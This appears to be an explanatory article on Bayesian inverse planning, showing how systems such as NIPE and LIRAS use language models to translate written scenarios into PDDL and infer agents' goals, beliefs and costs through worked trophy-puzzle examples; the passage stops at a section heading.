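# Inferring goals and preferences from written accounts of actions with Bayesian inverse planning

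## Inferring goals by inverting a model of planning

Inverse planning infers what someone wants from what they do. It inverts a model of how an agent with a given goal would choose actions, raising the probability of goals that would have made the observed actions likely and lowering the probability of others. Psychologists developed the method in the 2000s to explain how people understand one another, mostly using animations of figures moving through mazes. More recent work applies it to written accounts, using a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text, to turn the words into a form a computer can calculate with.

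*The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) describes a contestant, Alice, on an obstacle course with three trophies. The gold trophy is 2 steps east of her, the silver 3 steps south and the bronze 5 steps south. She walks 4 steps south. When asked which trophy she was trying to reach, the people who read this strongly favoured bronze. Gold was nearest, but Alice walked away from it, and if she had wanted silver she would have stopped a step earlier.

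To reproduce that judgment, a model needs a layout of the course, a list of what Alice could have done at each point, an estimate of how much effort each option would take under each possible goal, and a rule for turning those estimates into probabilities. It should also express its answer as a degree of confidence, since Alice may have wanted silver and overshot it.

### Bayes' rule and the choice rule

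A goal is a state of the world that the agent is trying to bring about, here the possession of one particular trophy. Actions have costs, such as time or effort, and reaching the goal brings a reward. The prior is the probability of each goal before the observer takes the actions into account, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. Between them stands the action likelihood, the probability that an agent with that goal would take the observed actions in that situation. Bayes' rule makes the posterior proportional to the prior times the action likelihood:

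P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × ∏ₜ [ exp(β·Q(aₜ)) / Σₐ exp(β·Q(a)) ]

Q(a) is minus the total cost of reaching the goal if the agent takes action a and then follows the lowest-cost plan. The sum is over all the actions available to the agent at that step, and the product is over the observed steps. The fraction in brackets is the Boltzmann-rational choice rule, under which the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its value, so better actions are more likely. β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β rises it makes fewer mistakes.

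Suppose that in Alice's case β is 1, each step costs 1, taking a trophy costs 1 and ends the game, and all three trophies are equally likely at the start. If Alice wants silver or bronze, south is the best direction on each of her first three steps. Any other direction would add two steps to her route, so the rule gives south a probability of 0.71 each time. These steps are strong evidence against gold but don't distinguish silver from bronze. The fourth step does, because it takes her south from the silver trophy's square. An Alice who wants bronze takes that step with probability 0.71, whereas an Alice who wants silver should pick up the trophy and continues south with a probability of only 0.09. The posterior is 89% for bronze, 11% for silver and less than 0.01% for gold.

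Increasing β to 2 raises the probability of bronze to 98%. At β = 1, a prior inversely proportional to each trophy's distance, like the one Ying and colleagues use, lowers it to 83%. The ranking of the trophies is the same in each version, but the probability of bronze depends on β and the prior, which the story about Alice does not specify.

### Why efficient action is informative

An agent's path is evidence of its goal because agents tend to take efficient routes, and each route fits some goals better than others. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people infer goals this way. Their 16 participants watched a small circle move across a grid with three marked goals, A, B and C, and a wall in the middle. Participants were told that the circles were aliens, each moving toward a different goal. The animation paused at chosen moments,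 and participants rated how likely each goal was.

In some trials the wall was solid and in others it had a gap. When the circle went round a solid wall, people gave A and B similar ratings, because the route was close to the shortest path to both. When the wall had a gap and the circle took exactly the same route, people rated B much lower, because a circle heading for B would have gone through the gap. An observer therefore has to know what the agent could have done as well as what it did, which is harder when the evidence is a text.

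The simplest model that Baker and colleagues compared gave the agent one fixed goal, so a detour could only be a mistake. It fitted people's ratings best at a low β of 0.5. A model in which the agent could change its goal along the way fitted the ratings better, with a best β of 2. A low β can therefore mean that the agent is careless or that the modeller has left the true explanation out of the hypotheses.

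In these mazes the agent knew everything about its surroundings. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) dropped that assumption and modelled observers who infer an actor's beliefs, desires and perceptions together. For example, someone who walks past a café, looks round the corner and comes back has taken an inefficient route to the café. The route makes sense if the walker hoped for a better café round the corner and could not see from the start that there was none.

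An observer can use the cost of an action to infer how strongly someone wants something, as well as what they want. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that people, from an early age, assume that others maximise utility, meaning expected reward minus expected cost. On this assumption, an agent acts only if the expected reward exceeds the expected cost. Someone who climbs to the top shelf for an orange must therefore want it a good deal, while someone who takes one from the table may want it a lot or hardly at all. Declining an easy task suggests that the agent expects little reward from it, but declining a hard task is weak evidence either way.

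Children seem to reason along these lines. In one experiment that Jara-Ettinger and colleagues review, a puppet chose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, but chose cookies when they were closer. Five-year-olds said that the puppet preferred crackers, the food it had chosen when the distances were equal. If they had equated choice with preference, they would have concluded that it liked both the same.

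The theory has two limits as a way to infer preferences from behaviour. First, an action shows an observer only the balance of reward and cost, and different combinations of the two can produce the same action. A man who walks the long way home may be avoiding something on the short route, or he may like walking. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suppose that people settle such cases by assuming by default that actions are costly and outcomes are rewarding, unless that explanation fails. Second, they present the calculus as a description of how people think others choose. Real choices depart from it in many economic settings, so a model can closely match the judgements of human observers and still be wrong about the person they observe.

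### What changes when the evidence is a text

An inverse-planning model needs a model of the world the agent plans in. For the maze experiments, the researchers wrote that model themselves, specifying every wall and permitted move. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* that every probabilistic model of this kind so far covers one particular agent in one particular task. A text could instead supply the details of the world. In model synthesis, a language model writes a formal model of one situation from its description.

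Language is well suited to part of this job because it can convey information that pictures don't show. This includes rules, such as each door opening only with a key of a different colour; hidden facts, such as a cupboard being locked from the inside; and desires that an observer would otherwise have to infer.

Descriptions also leave out much more than films do. A reader of "Alice picked up a red key" can't tell where the key lay, whether a green one was nearer, or how far she walked to get it. The choice rule needs all of these to evaluate her options. A description is underspecified when it fits several situations or courses of action that would support different inferences. The writer's choice of what to include may also be evidence. To use that evidence, a model needs an observation model, which gives the probability that a given course of events would be reported in those words.

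How much of this matters depends on what the words have to supply:

- **Words for the rules, pictures for the actions.** The text explains which key opens which door, and an image or animation shows the agent's path. The observer misses none of the visible steps, and the main risk is a misreading of the rules. LIRAS, a system that combines written and visual input, works on material of this kind.
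- **Words for both.** The scenario with Alice belongs here, as do the other puzzles that Ying and colleagues wrote for their system NIPE. The rules are explicit and the set of goals is closed, but the map is only as exact as the sentences about it.
- **A story with no stated rules.** A woman walks down the street, stops, turns and runs back the way she came. Nothing in the text lists her options or their costs, and the reader has to supply both from general knowledge, together with the possible goals.

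### Early programs that read stories

Computer scientists worked on stories without stated rules long before language models existed. They called the task plan recognition, and many of the early programs used logic to check whether the observed behaviour was sufficient or necessary for some plan. Eugene Charniak and Robert Goldman at Brown University used probability instead. *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition* (Charniak and Goldman, 1991) describes a store of facts about the world and rules that use those facts to build a Bayesian network, a graph whose arrows show which events influence which. Evaluating the network gave the most probable plans. Later researchers usually cite the version in *A Bayesian Model of Plan Recognition* (Charniak and Goldman, 1993).

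*Dynamic Construction of Belief Networks* (Goldman and Charniak, 2013), a 1990 paper put online in 2013, describes Wimp3, a program that reads a story one word at a time, and traces it through the sentence "Jack went to the liquor-store." A parser passes on each word with its grammatical relations, and rules add nodes to the network for what the word might refer to. The program then evaluates the affected part of the network, drops the improbable readings and expands the rest. Once a liquor store becomes probable, the program adds the hypothesis that Jack plans to buy liquor there. "Went" can also mean "died", but the grammar of the sentence rules out that reading before the program tries to explain Jack's death.

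They also saw that a story is a different kind of evidence from an observed scene. In *Plan Recognition in Stories and in Life*, which dates from 1989, Charniak and Goldman (2013) consider a story in which a man has killed himself and there was a rope in the closet. Readers suspect a hanging, although in life the rope would mean little, since closets contain many things. Charniak and Goldman argue that readers can infer more from a story because writers mention what is relevant. If an object with a role in a plan already under discussion is k times as likely to be mentioned as an arbitrary object, then by Bayes' rule the mention of the rope multiplies the probability that it had such a role by k. They guess that k is very large, because a writer leaves out nearly everything in a scene. This is a rudimentary observation model, and they had no data from which to estimate k or most of their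 other probabilities.

Inverse planning differs from the earlier probabilistic programs mainly in where the action likelihood comes from. Baker and colleagues observe that those programs either assumed the probabilities of actions given goals or estimated them from many recorded examples. A planner can calculate them from the costs alone, even for a situation nobody has seen before. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) had already used this to predict what an agent would do after its surroundings changed. But the planner needs explicit options and costs, which stories like Jack's seldom provide.

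### Measuring agreement with people

Alice is a character in a puzzle and has no true goal, so researchers compare a model's posterior with the judgments of human readers. The usual measure is the correlation between the model's probabilities and the participants' mean ratings across all scenarios and goals. A correlation of 1 means that the ratings rise linearly with the probabilities, and 0 means that there is no linear relation. Ying and colleagues, for example, asked readers to rate each trophy from 1 ("definitely not this trophy") to 7 ("definitely this trophy") and averaged the ratings of 14 to 16 people per scenario.

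Even a crude model can correlate highly with people's judgments. In the first maze experiment of Baker and colleagues, the model with changeable goals reached a correlation of 0.97, and a crude rule that used only the circle's latest move reached 0.96. The two gave nearly the same answer on most trials, but they differed when the latest move was ambiguous and the earlier route was not. On those trials, people rated one goal nearly twice as likely as the other, as the planning model predicted, while the crude rule gave them about equal ratings. A few well-chosen scenarios like these can reveal more about how people reason than the overall correlation does. Correlation also ignores scale, so a model can be far too confident throughout and still score well.

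People also disagree with one another, so their average ratings are partly due to chance, which no model can predict. The noise ceiling estimates how well a model could do despite this. Researchers randomly split the participants into two halves, correlate the average ratings of the two halves, and usually repeat this over many splits. A model whose predictions correlate with the average ratings at 0.80 is close to the ceiling if the halves correlate at 0.82, but well short of it if they correlate at 0.97.

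A model can exceed the noise ceiling because the ceiling is the correlation between the averages of two halves of the participants, while the model is normally scored against the average of all of them, which is less noisy. If the two halves correlate at 0.80, standard test theory implies that a model with every underlying mean exactly right would correlate at about 0.94 with the full average. A model that scores 0.85 in such a study is above the ceiling but can still improve. Ying and colleagues report no ceiling for their trophy puzzles, so their correlations can be used to rank models but not to determine how much of the remaining gap comes from disagreement among the readers.

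## Turning a written scenario into a planning problem

Before a planner can calculate how much time or effort each of Alice's options would take, the written scenario has to be converted into a formal description of what the course contains, what she can do there and what each action changes. NIPE and LIRAS use a language model to write much of this description, and both express it in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a notation from 1998 that is common in robotics and automated planning.

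As *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a PDDL specification has two files. The domain file defines the types of object, the predicates (statements that can be true or false of an object, such as "the door is locked") and the actions, each with its preconditions and effects. The problem file lists the objects in one situation, the starting facts and the goal. A planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting facts to the goal. In inverse planning the goal is unknown, so the system keeps everything else fixed and calculates the cost of reaching each candidate goal.

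### How NIPE translates a puzzle

The trophy puzzles contain sentences about the layout of the course, its rules and Alice's actions, and NIPE uses GPT-3.5 to translate each kind into a different kind of code. The prompt contains two or three examples of text paired with code, which Ying and colleagues drew at random from other puzzles of the same family, followed by the new text. They chose GPT-3.5 to show that a smaller model is good enough when it only has to translate and a separate program does the reasoning. They sampled its output at a temperature of 1.2, which makes repeated attempts differ. If a translation failed their tests, for instance because the code would not run, they rejected it and the model tried again.

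Each sentence about the layout becomes a condition on a random generator of grid maps. The generator produces only maps that meet all the conditions, and each map is a complete PDDL scene with a position for Alice and for every object. In one example, the gold trophy is behind a green door, the silver is behind "a yellow and red door" and the bronze is behind a red door. The translation assigns the trophies to rooms A, B and C and lists the obstacles in front of each room: green for A, yellow and red for B, red for C. It also records which colours of key exist and how many keys a door takes. The text doesn't specify the keys' positions, so the generator chooses them, and they can differ between maps generated from the same text.

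A sentence about the rules becomes a PDDL action. One puzzle states that "Each lock can be unlocked with a key with the same color", and adds that a key works only once. Lightly simplified, with the variable names written out, the corresponding code is:

```
(:action unlock
  :parameters   (?agent - agent  ?key - key  ?door - door)
  :precondition (and (has ?agent ?key)
                     (locked ?door)
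                     (next-to ?agent ?door)
                     (exists (?colour - color)
                        (and (iscolor ?key ?colour)
                             (iscolor ?door ?colour))))
  :effect       (and (not (locked ?door))
                     (not (has ?agent ?key))))
```

The names with question marks stand for any agent, key or door. The preconditions require the agent to have the key and stand next to a locked door of the same colour. The effects unlock the door and take the key from the agent, so each key works only once. If keys were reusable, the last line would be left out. In the puzzles where a key opens only doors of a different colour, the colour condition has to be reversed.

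In this step Ying and colleagues let the language model change only the unlock action. They gave it examples from the same-colour puzzles to see whether it could write the action for the different-colour ones. Keeping the rest of the domain file fixed prevents many mistakes, but it also limits the system to obstacle courses with keys and doors. Someone has to supply a different domain file for any other kind of scenario.

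Sentences about Alice's actions come in two forms. "Walking 3 steps East" becomes a sequence of three moves that the choice rule can evaluate one by one. "Picking up two keys" becomes a condition on her subgoals, the intermediate states she reaches on the way to a trophy. For a red key, the code is a logical statement that there is a key, Alice has it, and it is red. Like the sentence, the code doesn't specify her route to the key.

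### How LIRAS describes the agent as well

NIPE uses much the same agent in every puzzle, a contestant who can see the whole course and wants one of three trophies. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents LIRAS (Language-Informed Rational Agent Synthesis), a system designed to also handle agents with false beliefs, unknown tastes or a dislike of certain terrain. It receives written instructions, a question and a series of images of an agent moving about a grid. LIRAS uses Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fairly small model that accepts both text and images, for all the translation.

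First, Gemini writes the environment model as a complete PDDL domain file, not just a single action. Every scenario uses the same prompt, which contains one worked example about a boy trying to reach balls and plates in cabinets. From this example, Gemini has to write domains for a student choosing among food trucks, an astronaut crossing alien terrain, and players looking for gems in mazes with locked doors. If the cost of walking depends on the ground, the prompt asks for a separate action for each kind of ground, so that stepping right can have different costs on white and black squares.

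Gemini then writes the agent model, in the form of a short configuration file with these settings:

| Setting | What it determines | Example in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Whether the agent sees the whole map and, if not, what is out of sight and what blocks the view | Balls inside boxes, with black terrain blocking the view |
| Goals | The goals that the observer considers, including combinations | Getting home, or getting home with a pizza |
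| Costs | The sets of action costs that the observer considers | Black terrain harder to cross than white, equally hard, or easier |
| Query | What the question asks about | Beliefs, goals, rewards or costs |
| Temperature | How reliably the agent chooses the best action | 1 by default, with lower values for more rational agents |

The temperature is the inverse of β, so the default corresponds to β = 1. In principle, a description of an erratic agent could lead the language model to set a lower β. LIRAS gives equal prior probability to all the possibilities in the file. A goal that the language model omits has a prior of zero, so no observed action can make it more probable.

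The maze scenarios show how written rules can change the inferred goal. Ying and colleagues kept the images the same and changed only the rules, so that a door needed two keys, a key could open any number of doors of its colour, or a key opened doors of a different colour. In one maze, the agent walks up and then right, towards gem B and a distant blue key. If each key opens only one door, the path suggests the goal is gem B, because an agent who wanted gem A would have gone for the closer keys on the left. If keys are reusable, the distant key alone opens both blue doors on the way to gem A, and LIRAS rates A and B about equally likely.

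LIRAS reads the agent's actions from the images. It divides each frame into grid cells, and Gemini identifies the object in each cell and writes PDDL facts about its position, colour and shape. The program then compares successive frames and picks the action that best explains the change between them. Ying and colleagues worked cell by cell because models at the time were unreliable at reading a whole scene.

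They also asked two models to describe the images in prose, to test a text-only system on the same material. For the maze in which the agent goes up and then right, Gemini 2.0 Flash described a player who moved down one square and then up one. GPT-4o described a player who collected one blue key on the left and another on the right. Inverse planning from either account would have explained actions the agent never took. Most written accounts in this field come from researchers who know exactly what happened in the scenario, and these examples suggest that the results depend heavily on that knowledge.

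### From planning problems to probabilistic programs

NIPE applies a more general proposal by Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023) in *From Word Models to World Models*. They model thinking as running a probabilistic program. Some values in such a program are random, so it defines a probability distribution over possible worlds. The program has a world model, which describes how things might be and what causes what; conditions, which are the evidence; and a query, which is the question. A language model can translate sentences into any of these. In Alice's case, the map generator, the rules and the model of how she chooses make up the world model, her steps are the condition, and the query is which trophy she wants.

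In the trophy puzzles the text supplies nearly all the structure that the program needs. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, turned to descriptions that leave much of it out. Their scenarios are short reports on tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon, with questions about how strong each athlete is, how hard they tried in a given match and who will win the next one. Their system, which they call a Model Synthesis Architecture, uses the language model Llama-3.1-70B and works through the following steps:

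1. It translates the observations and questions into code. At this point the code refers to functions that do not exist yet, such as one for an athlete's strength.
2. It writes out relevant background knowledge in ordinary language, for instance that stronger athletes tend to row faster.
3. Together with this background, it draws up a graph of which quantities depend on which others. Wong and colleagues found that the final program matched the background text better when they included this step.
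4. It writes the full program in WebPPL, a probabilistic programming language, filling in the missing functions.
5. It runs the program and reads off the answers.

In the first three steps, the language model scores several candidates and passes the best one to the next step. The programs contain no planner, because the question is how well the athletes perform, not which action they choose. The language model also supplies details that the text leaves out. When a commentator mentioned that an athlete had taken an energy drink, one program multiplied the athlete's pulling strength by 1.3. For a pulled shoulder muscle, another multiplied it by 0.7. Neither number is in the commentary, but both affect the result as much as anything in the text.

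Chandra and colleagues applied the same approach to inferring beliefs and goals. Their language model, DeepSeek v4, writes code in memo, a programming language with built-in terms for what agents know, think, want and choose. In one of their stories, Travis lives in San Diego and wants to visit his friend Rachel at a University of California campus. He looks up which campus she attends and buys a plane ticket. The question is whether he thinks she studies at Irvine, which is a short drive from San Diego.

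The language model listed nine campuses and three ways to travel, and gave each of the 27 combinations a score. Flying scores 5 for Berkeley and −2 for Irvine, while driving scores 1 for Berkeley and 4 for Irvine. The memo program then applies the Boltzmann-rational choice rule and Bayes' rule, starting with all nine campuses equally likely. With β set to 1, these scores give Irvine a probability of less than 0.1%, compared with about 27% for Berkeley and 26% for Davis. The scores are guesses, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on the one for flying to Irvine. Raising it from −2 to 2 increases Irvine's probability to only about 3%. Checking a synthesised model this way is worthwhile whenever its numbers come from the language model and not from the story.

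### Code that runs but misstates the text

All of these systems test whether the code runs, which is much easier than testing whether it matches the description. The last stage of Wong and colleagues' Model Synthesis Architecture accepts the first program that compiles and returns an answer. When the researchers read the programs, they found some that departed from the text. Some background descriptions said that a canoe team's result depends on its rowers' average speed, but the programs did not always take an average. The programs also often failed to represent that a shoulder injury affects only later matches, until the researchers gave the language model a library of functions for reasoning about time.

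An error like this can reverse an inference without causing any visible failure. In one of the different-colour puzzles, the gold and silver trophies are behind a yellow door, the bronze trophy is behind a red door, and Alice picks up a yellow key. The key can't open the yellow door, so bronze is the likely goal. If the language model copies the same-colour rule from the examples in its prompt, the code is still valid and the planner still finds a route to every trophy, but the system infers that Alice probably wants gold or silver.

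How often this happens depends on the task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that over 96% of language-model translations into PDDL were syntactically correct, but that only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning on a benchmark called Planetarium. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, got much better results translating video game testers' descriptions of what they wanted to test. All six models they compared were correct more than 92% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 96%. The two results are hard to compare, partly because the testers' sentences only had to be turned into goals. In inverse planning the language model often has to write the rules as well, so the higher figures probably overstate how accurate it would be. Benchmarks like these also require a correct answer to compare with, and the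 survey points out that a new domain has none.

One of two safeguards researchers have tried is to have the language model write in a more restrictive language. Chandra and colleagues give the example of Zoe, who is looking for Ali without knowing which bar he has gone to. An easy mistake in WebPPL produces a program that runs but gives Zoe and Ali a nearly 100% chance of meeting, as if she knew where he was. The equivalent mistake in memo produces an error message, because memo keeps track of which agent knows what. But memo can't detect a wrong score in Travis's table or a reversed rule about keys.

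The other safeguard compares the code with the text. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) gives both to a second language model, along with the results of automatic checks, and instructs it to reject a problem that is formally valid but appears weaker than the one described. This addresses the right kind of error, but the second model may misread a sentence in the same way as the first.

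The examples people write for the model to imitate can also introduce mistakes. In one cost profile in the LIRAS prompt, a step right on white terrain costs 4, while a step in any other direction costs 1. This is presumably a slip, since the example is meant to show costs that vary with the terrain, but it would not stop any program from running.

### What the description still has to spell out

LIRAS needs more explicit instructions than a human reader does. Ying and colleagues added the grid size and a list of the available actions to the text, and they instructed the language model not to invent other actions. The list matters because an extra or missing action changes the action likelihood, even if the agent never considers it. The rules must also state facts that readers would take for granted, such as that people cannot walk through buildings.

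The worlds also have to be discrete, with separate squares and separate steps, which Ying and colleagues attribute mainly to PDDL. They add that LIRAS can't yet capture the complexities of interaction among several agents, especially when they compete. Other formal languages may allow more flexibility in representing physical detail. Chandra and colleagues connected memo to a physics simulator and modelled an observer who sees an agent jump and infers that a wall must be in the way. The agent in that model chooses among pushes of different strengths and directions. But they wrote the model by hand, so it doesn't show that a language model could produce a similar one from a description.

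A language model given more freedom may still write programs that stay close to the examples in its prompt, as Wong and colleagues found. Their model could rearrange familiar parts to suit a new sport, but it had difficulty inventing a new kind of part when the text required one. For example, it could not interpret remarks like "Kai was fast until he rolled his ankle in match 4" until one of the examples included events ordered in time.

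### One interpretation for each text

NIPE is careful about uncertainty over Alice's goal, but it has no probabilities for what the sentences mean. Ying and colleagues describe the translation as "bottom-up" and non-Bayesian: the language model goes from words to code, and the inference treats the code as given. A fully Bayesian reader would consider every formal model m that the text might describe and weight the conclusions accordingly:

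P(goal | text) = Σₘ P(m | text) × P(goal | m)

Here P(goal | m) is the posterior that inverse planning gives if m is the right interpretation. NIPE and LIRAS in effect assign probability 1 to a single m.

The "yellow and red door" in front of the silver trophy could be two doors, one of each colour, or one door in two colours. NIPE translates it as two doors. In that puzzle a key opens only doors of a different colour, and Alice picks up a red key. If there are two doors, the red key opens the yellow one, so she may be going for silver. If there is one door that is partly red, the key won't open it, and gold becomes the better explanation. A reader who was unsure would give silver a probability between the probabilities for the two cases. NIPE instead gives the answer for two doors, as confidently as if the text had been clear. The critic described earlier would not help, since its instructions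 are to accept any problem that matches one reasonable literal interpretation.

Ying and colleagues suggest reversing the translation by starting from possible formal models, estimating how likely each one is to produce the description's words, and applying Bayes' rule. That would require an observation model, and a language model might supply its probabilities. A simpler approach is to translate the same text several times and combine the results. Wong and colleagues do something like this to represent differences between people, simulating ten participants for each scenario with a separate program for each participant. However, the programs were often too similar, and the simulated answers varied less than those of real participants. If a language model is consistently biased toward one interpretation, repeated translations will agree even when the sentence is ambiguous.

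## Computing which goal best explains the described actions

Once the language model has turned a puzzle into code, NIPE no longer needs the words. It applies Bayes' rule and the Boltzmann-rational choice rule in the form given earlier, with a prior that favours nearby trophies. Ying and colleagues write this prior as follows:

P(g | s₀) ∝ 1 / C(g)

Here s₀ is the starting layout and C(g) is the cost of the shortest plan from s₀ to trophy g, so a trophy twice as far away has half the prior probability.

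The distance to a trophy matters in itself only in the prior. The choice rule compares actions with one another, so adding the same amount to the cost of each leaves their probabilities unchanged. Under this rule, a direct first step towards a trophy 50 squares away is therefore as probable as a direct first step towards one 5 squares away.

NIPE finds the costs with A* search, a standard planning algorithm. A* keeps a list of partly built plans and always extends the one with the lowest total of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. If the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost, the first complete plan that A* finds has the lowest cost. In a course with locked doors, the lowest-cost plan includes any detour to fetch keys, so the best first step can lead away from the trophy.

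Because there are only three trophies to compare, NIPE can calculate the exact posterior for that map and those rules without sampling goals. In pilot runs, the answers varied little between translations and between maps, so Ying and colleagues used a single valid translation and map for each puzzle.

### Alice's four steps

In the earlier trophy puzzle, Alice walks 4 steps south, past the silver trophy and towards the bronze, with the gold to the east. Suppose that β is 1, each step costs 1, and she can always move in any of the four directions. Unlike in the earlier calculation, the model here has no action for picking up a trophy.

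| | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance at the start | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Prior | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Probability of step 1 south | 0.096 | 0.711 | 0.711 |
| Probability of step 2 south | 0.060 | 0.711 | 0.711 |
| Probability of step 3 south | 0.060 | 0.711 | 0.711 |
| Probability of step 4 south | 0.060 | 0.250 | 0.711 |
| Product of the four steps | 0.00002 | 0.090 | 0.256 |
| Prior × product | 0.00001 | 0.029 | 0.050 |
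| Posterior | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The priors are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/5, each divided by their sum of 1.033. The probability of a step towards the goal is 1 / (1 + 3e⁻²), or 0.711, because each of the other three directions would add two steps to the route.

If she wants gold, her first step south adds two steps to her route and has a probability of only 0.096. After that she has two good moves, north and east, so the probability of continuing south falls to 0.060. Gold starts as the most probable trophy, but its probability is close to zero after two steps.

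After three steps south, silver is more probable than bronze, at 62% to 37%, because the steps fit both trophies equally well and silver had the higher prior. The fourth step takes her off the silver trophy's square. This step is 2.8 times as probable when she wants bronze as when she wants silver, which outweighs silver's higher prior and almost exactly reverses the two probabilities.

In this version, however, an Alice who wants silver has nothing sensible to do at that point. She has to move, and all four directions take her one step away, so each has a probability of 0.25. Putting the pick-up action back lowers the probability that she continues south to 0.09. This changes the result considerably, and it also changes the effect of β:

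| β | Probability of bronze without a pick-up action | Probability of bronze with a pick-up action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53% | 65% |
| 1 | 63% | 83% |
| 2 | 69% | 97% |
| Very high | 71% | 100% |

Omitting an action from the list can limit the inference in a way that adjusting β cannot fix. Without a pick-up action, all the moves from the silver square are equally bad, so walking on does not look like a mistake at any value of β, and the probability of bronze cannot exceed 71%. Adding a pick-up action makes walking on clearly worse than taking the trophy, and the probability of bronze then approaches certainty as β rises.

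### Agents that plan only part of the way

NIPE evaluates every action against a complete, optimal plan, so the observer must solve the puzzle for every possible goal. It also treats every departure from the best route as a random slip. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, argue that people often go wrong because they act before thinking the whole plan through. In one of their mazes, an agent that wants a blue gem uses its only key on the nearest door, when it needed to collect two others first. It can no longer reach the gem, but its actions still show what it wanted.

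Their model of such an agent works in four steps:

1. The agent draws a random search budget, which limits how many states of the maze it will consider. Medium budgets are the most common.
2. It runs a version of A* that usually, but not always, extends the most promising partial plan.
3. When the budget runs out, it carries out the plan it has, even if that plan stops short of the goal.
4. At the end of that plan, or if something unexpected happens, it plans again.

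An observer inverting this model has to consider every partial plan the agent might have formed, and there are too many to list. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), instead tracks a limited number of weighted samples, called particles. Each particle combines a goal with a guess at the agent's current plan. When the agent takes a step, SIPS raises the weights of particles that predicted it and lowers the others. It extends a particle's plan only when that plan runs out, so it never solves the whole puzzle in advance.

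Eventually, a few particles may carry nearly all the weight. SIPS can then copy the high-weight particles and drop the low-weight ones. It can also propose new goals close to the agent's current position, which brings back goals that it dropped too early. Or it can propose a replacement for part of a plan that has stopped matching the agent's path. In the main accuracy tests, ten particles per goal worked well without these last two kinds of proposal.

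The difference from random slips is clearest when an agent turns back. In another maze, the agent collects one key and then has to go back for a second one to reach the blue gem. SIPS's inferences at first pointed to a yellow gem and switched to blue when the agent turned back, as did the judgments of the eight people in a pilot study. A comparison model with Boltzmann-rational actions still gave yellow a high probability, since an agent that makes random slips may well undo its own steps. Across ten paths, the correlation with average human judgments was 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for the comparison model. The study was small, and some of the gap may come from the comparison model's noise setting, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues normally fixed at 1.

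They also tested SIPS on paths produced by five people. They knew these people's goals, unlike Alice's, so they could check whether SIPS inferred them correctly. Three quarters of the way through a path, SIPS ranked the true goal first in 79% of the mazes with three gems, compared with 33% for guessing. In a puzzle where people stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words, it did so 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

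### Adding beliefs, rewards and costs

LIRAS uses an extension of SIPS that Ying and colleagues call Sequential Inverse Agent Modeling (SIAM). SIAM lists combinations of a goal, a set of rewards, a set of action costs and an initial belief about the surroundings, whereas NIPE lists goals. Each combination starts with a weight. For each observed step, SIAM updates what the agent would believe, calculates the probability of the step under that combination, and multiplies the weight by that probability.

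SIAM updates step by step, as SIPS does, but does not model agents as having limited foresight. It evaluates actions by the cost of complete shortest paths and uses the Boltzmann-rational rule. It also needs no random sampling, because it goes through every combination. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) does the same by assigning one particle to each combination of goal and belief.

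LIRAS answers questions using the posterior over combinations. For a question about a goal, it returns a marginal probability, which is the sum of the posterior probabilities of all combinations that contain that goal. For a question about a quantity, such as how costly an astronaut finds a type of terrain, it returns an expected value, which is the average of the possible costs weighted by their posterior probabilities.

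Alice's puzzle can show how this works for rewards. Suppose that she either values all three trophies equally or values bronze by 3 more than the others, with the unit being the cost of one step, and that the two possibilities are equally likely. When rewards are in question, SIAM assumes that an agent picks a goal with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward minus the cost of getting there. With β at 1 throughout and no pick-up action, her four steps south give these posterior probabilities, leaving out gold, which is close to zero:

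| | Wants silver | Wants bronze | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values all trophies equally | 15% | 6% | 21% |
| Values bronze by 3 more | 9% | 70% | 79% |
| Total | 24% | 76% | |

The bottom row gives a 76% probability that she wants the bronze trophy. The estimated extra value she places on bronze is 0.79 × 3, or about 2.4, up from 1.5 before she moved. If the observer had considered only equal rewards, the probability for bronze would have been 28%, because this rule penalises distance much more heavily than NIPE's prior does. Allowing for a preference for bronze makes it easier to explain why she would pass two closer trophies.

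An agent's beliefs affect its choices through the value of each action. SIAM represents a belief as a list of possible states of the world with a weight for each, and removes any state that conflicts with what the agent sees. The value of an action is its weighted average value over the remaining states. Suppose an agent needs a key from one of two boxes. The route is 6 steps long if the agent goes towards the correct box and 10 if it goes towards the wrong one. If the agent thinks the left box is twice as likely to hold the key, going left takes 7.3 steps on average and going right takes 8.7. At β = 1, the agent goes left with probability 0.79. With the opposite belief, the probability would be 0.21, so a single step to the left is fairly good evidence of which box the agent thinks is more likely to hold the key.

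Averaging in this way takes much less computation than planning for every discovery the agent might make, but it values each action as if the agent would learn the true state immediately afterwards. An action that is useful only because it provides information, such as stopping to look round a corner, therefore appears to have no benefit.

### Scoring sentences about what an agent believes

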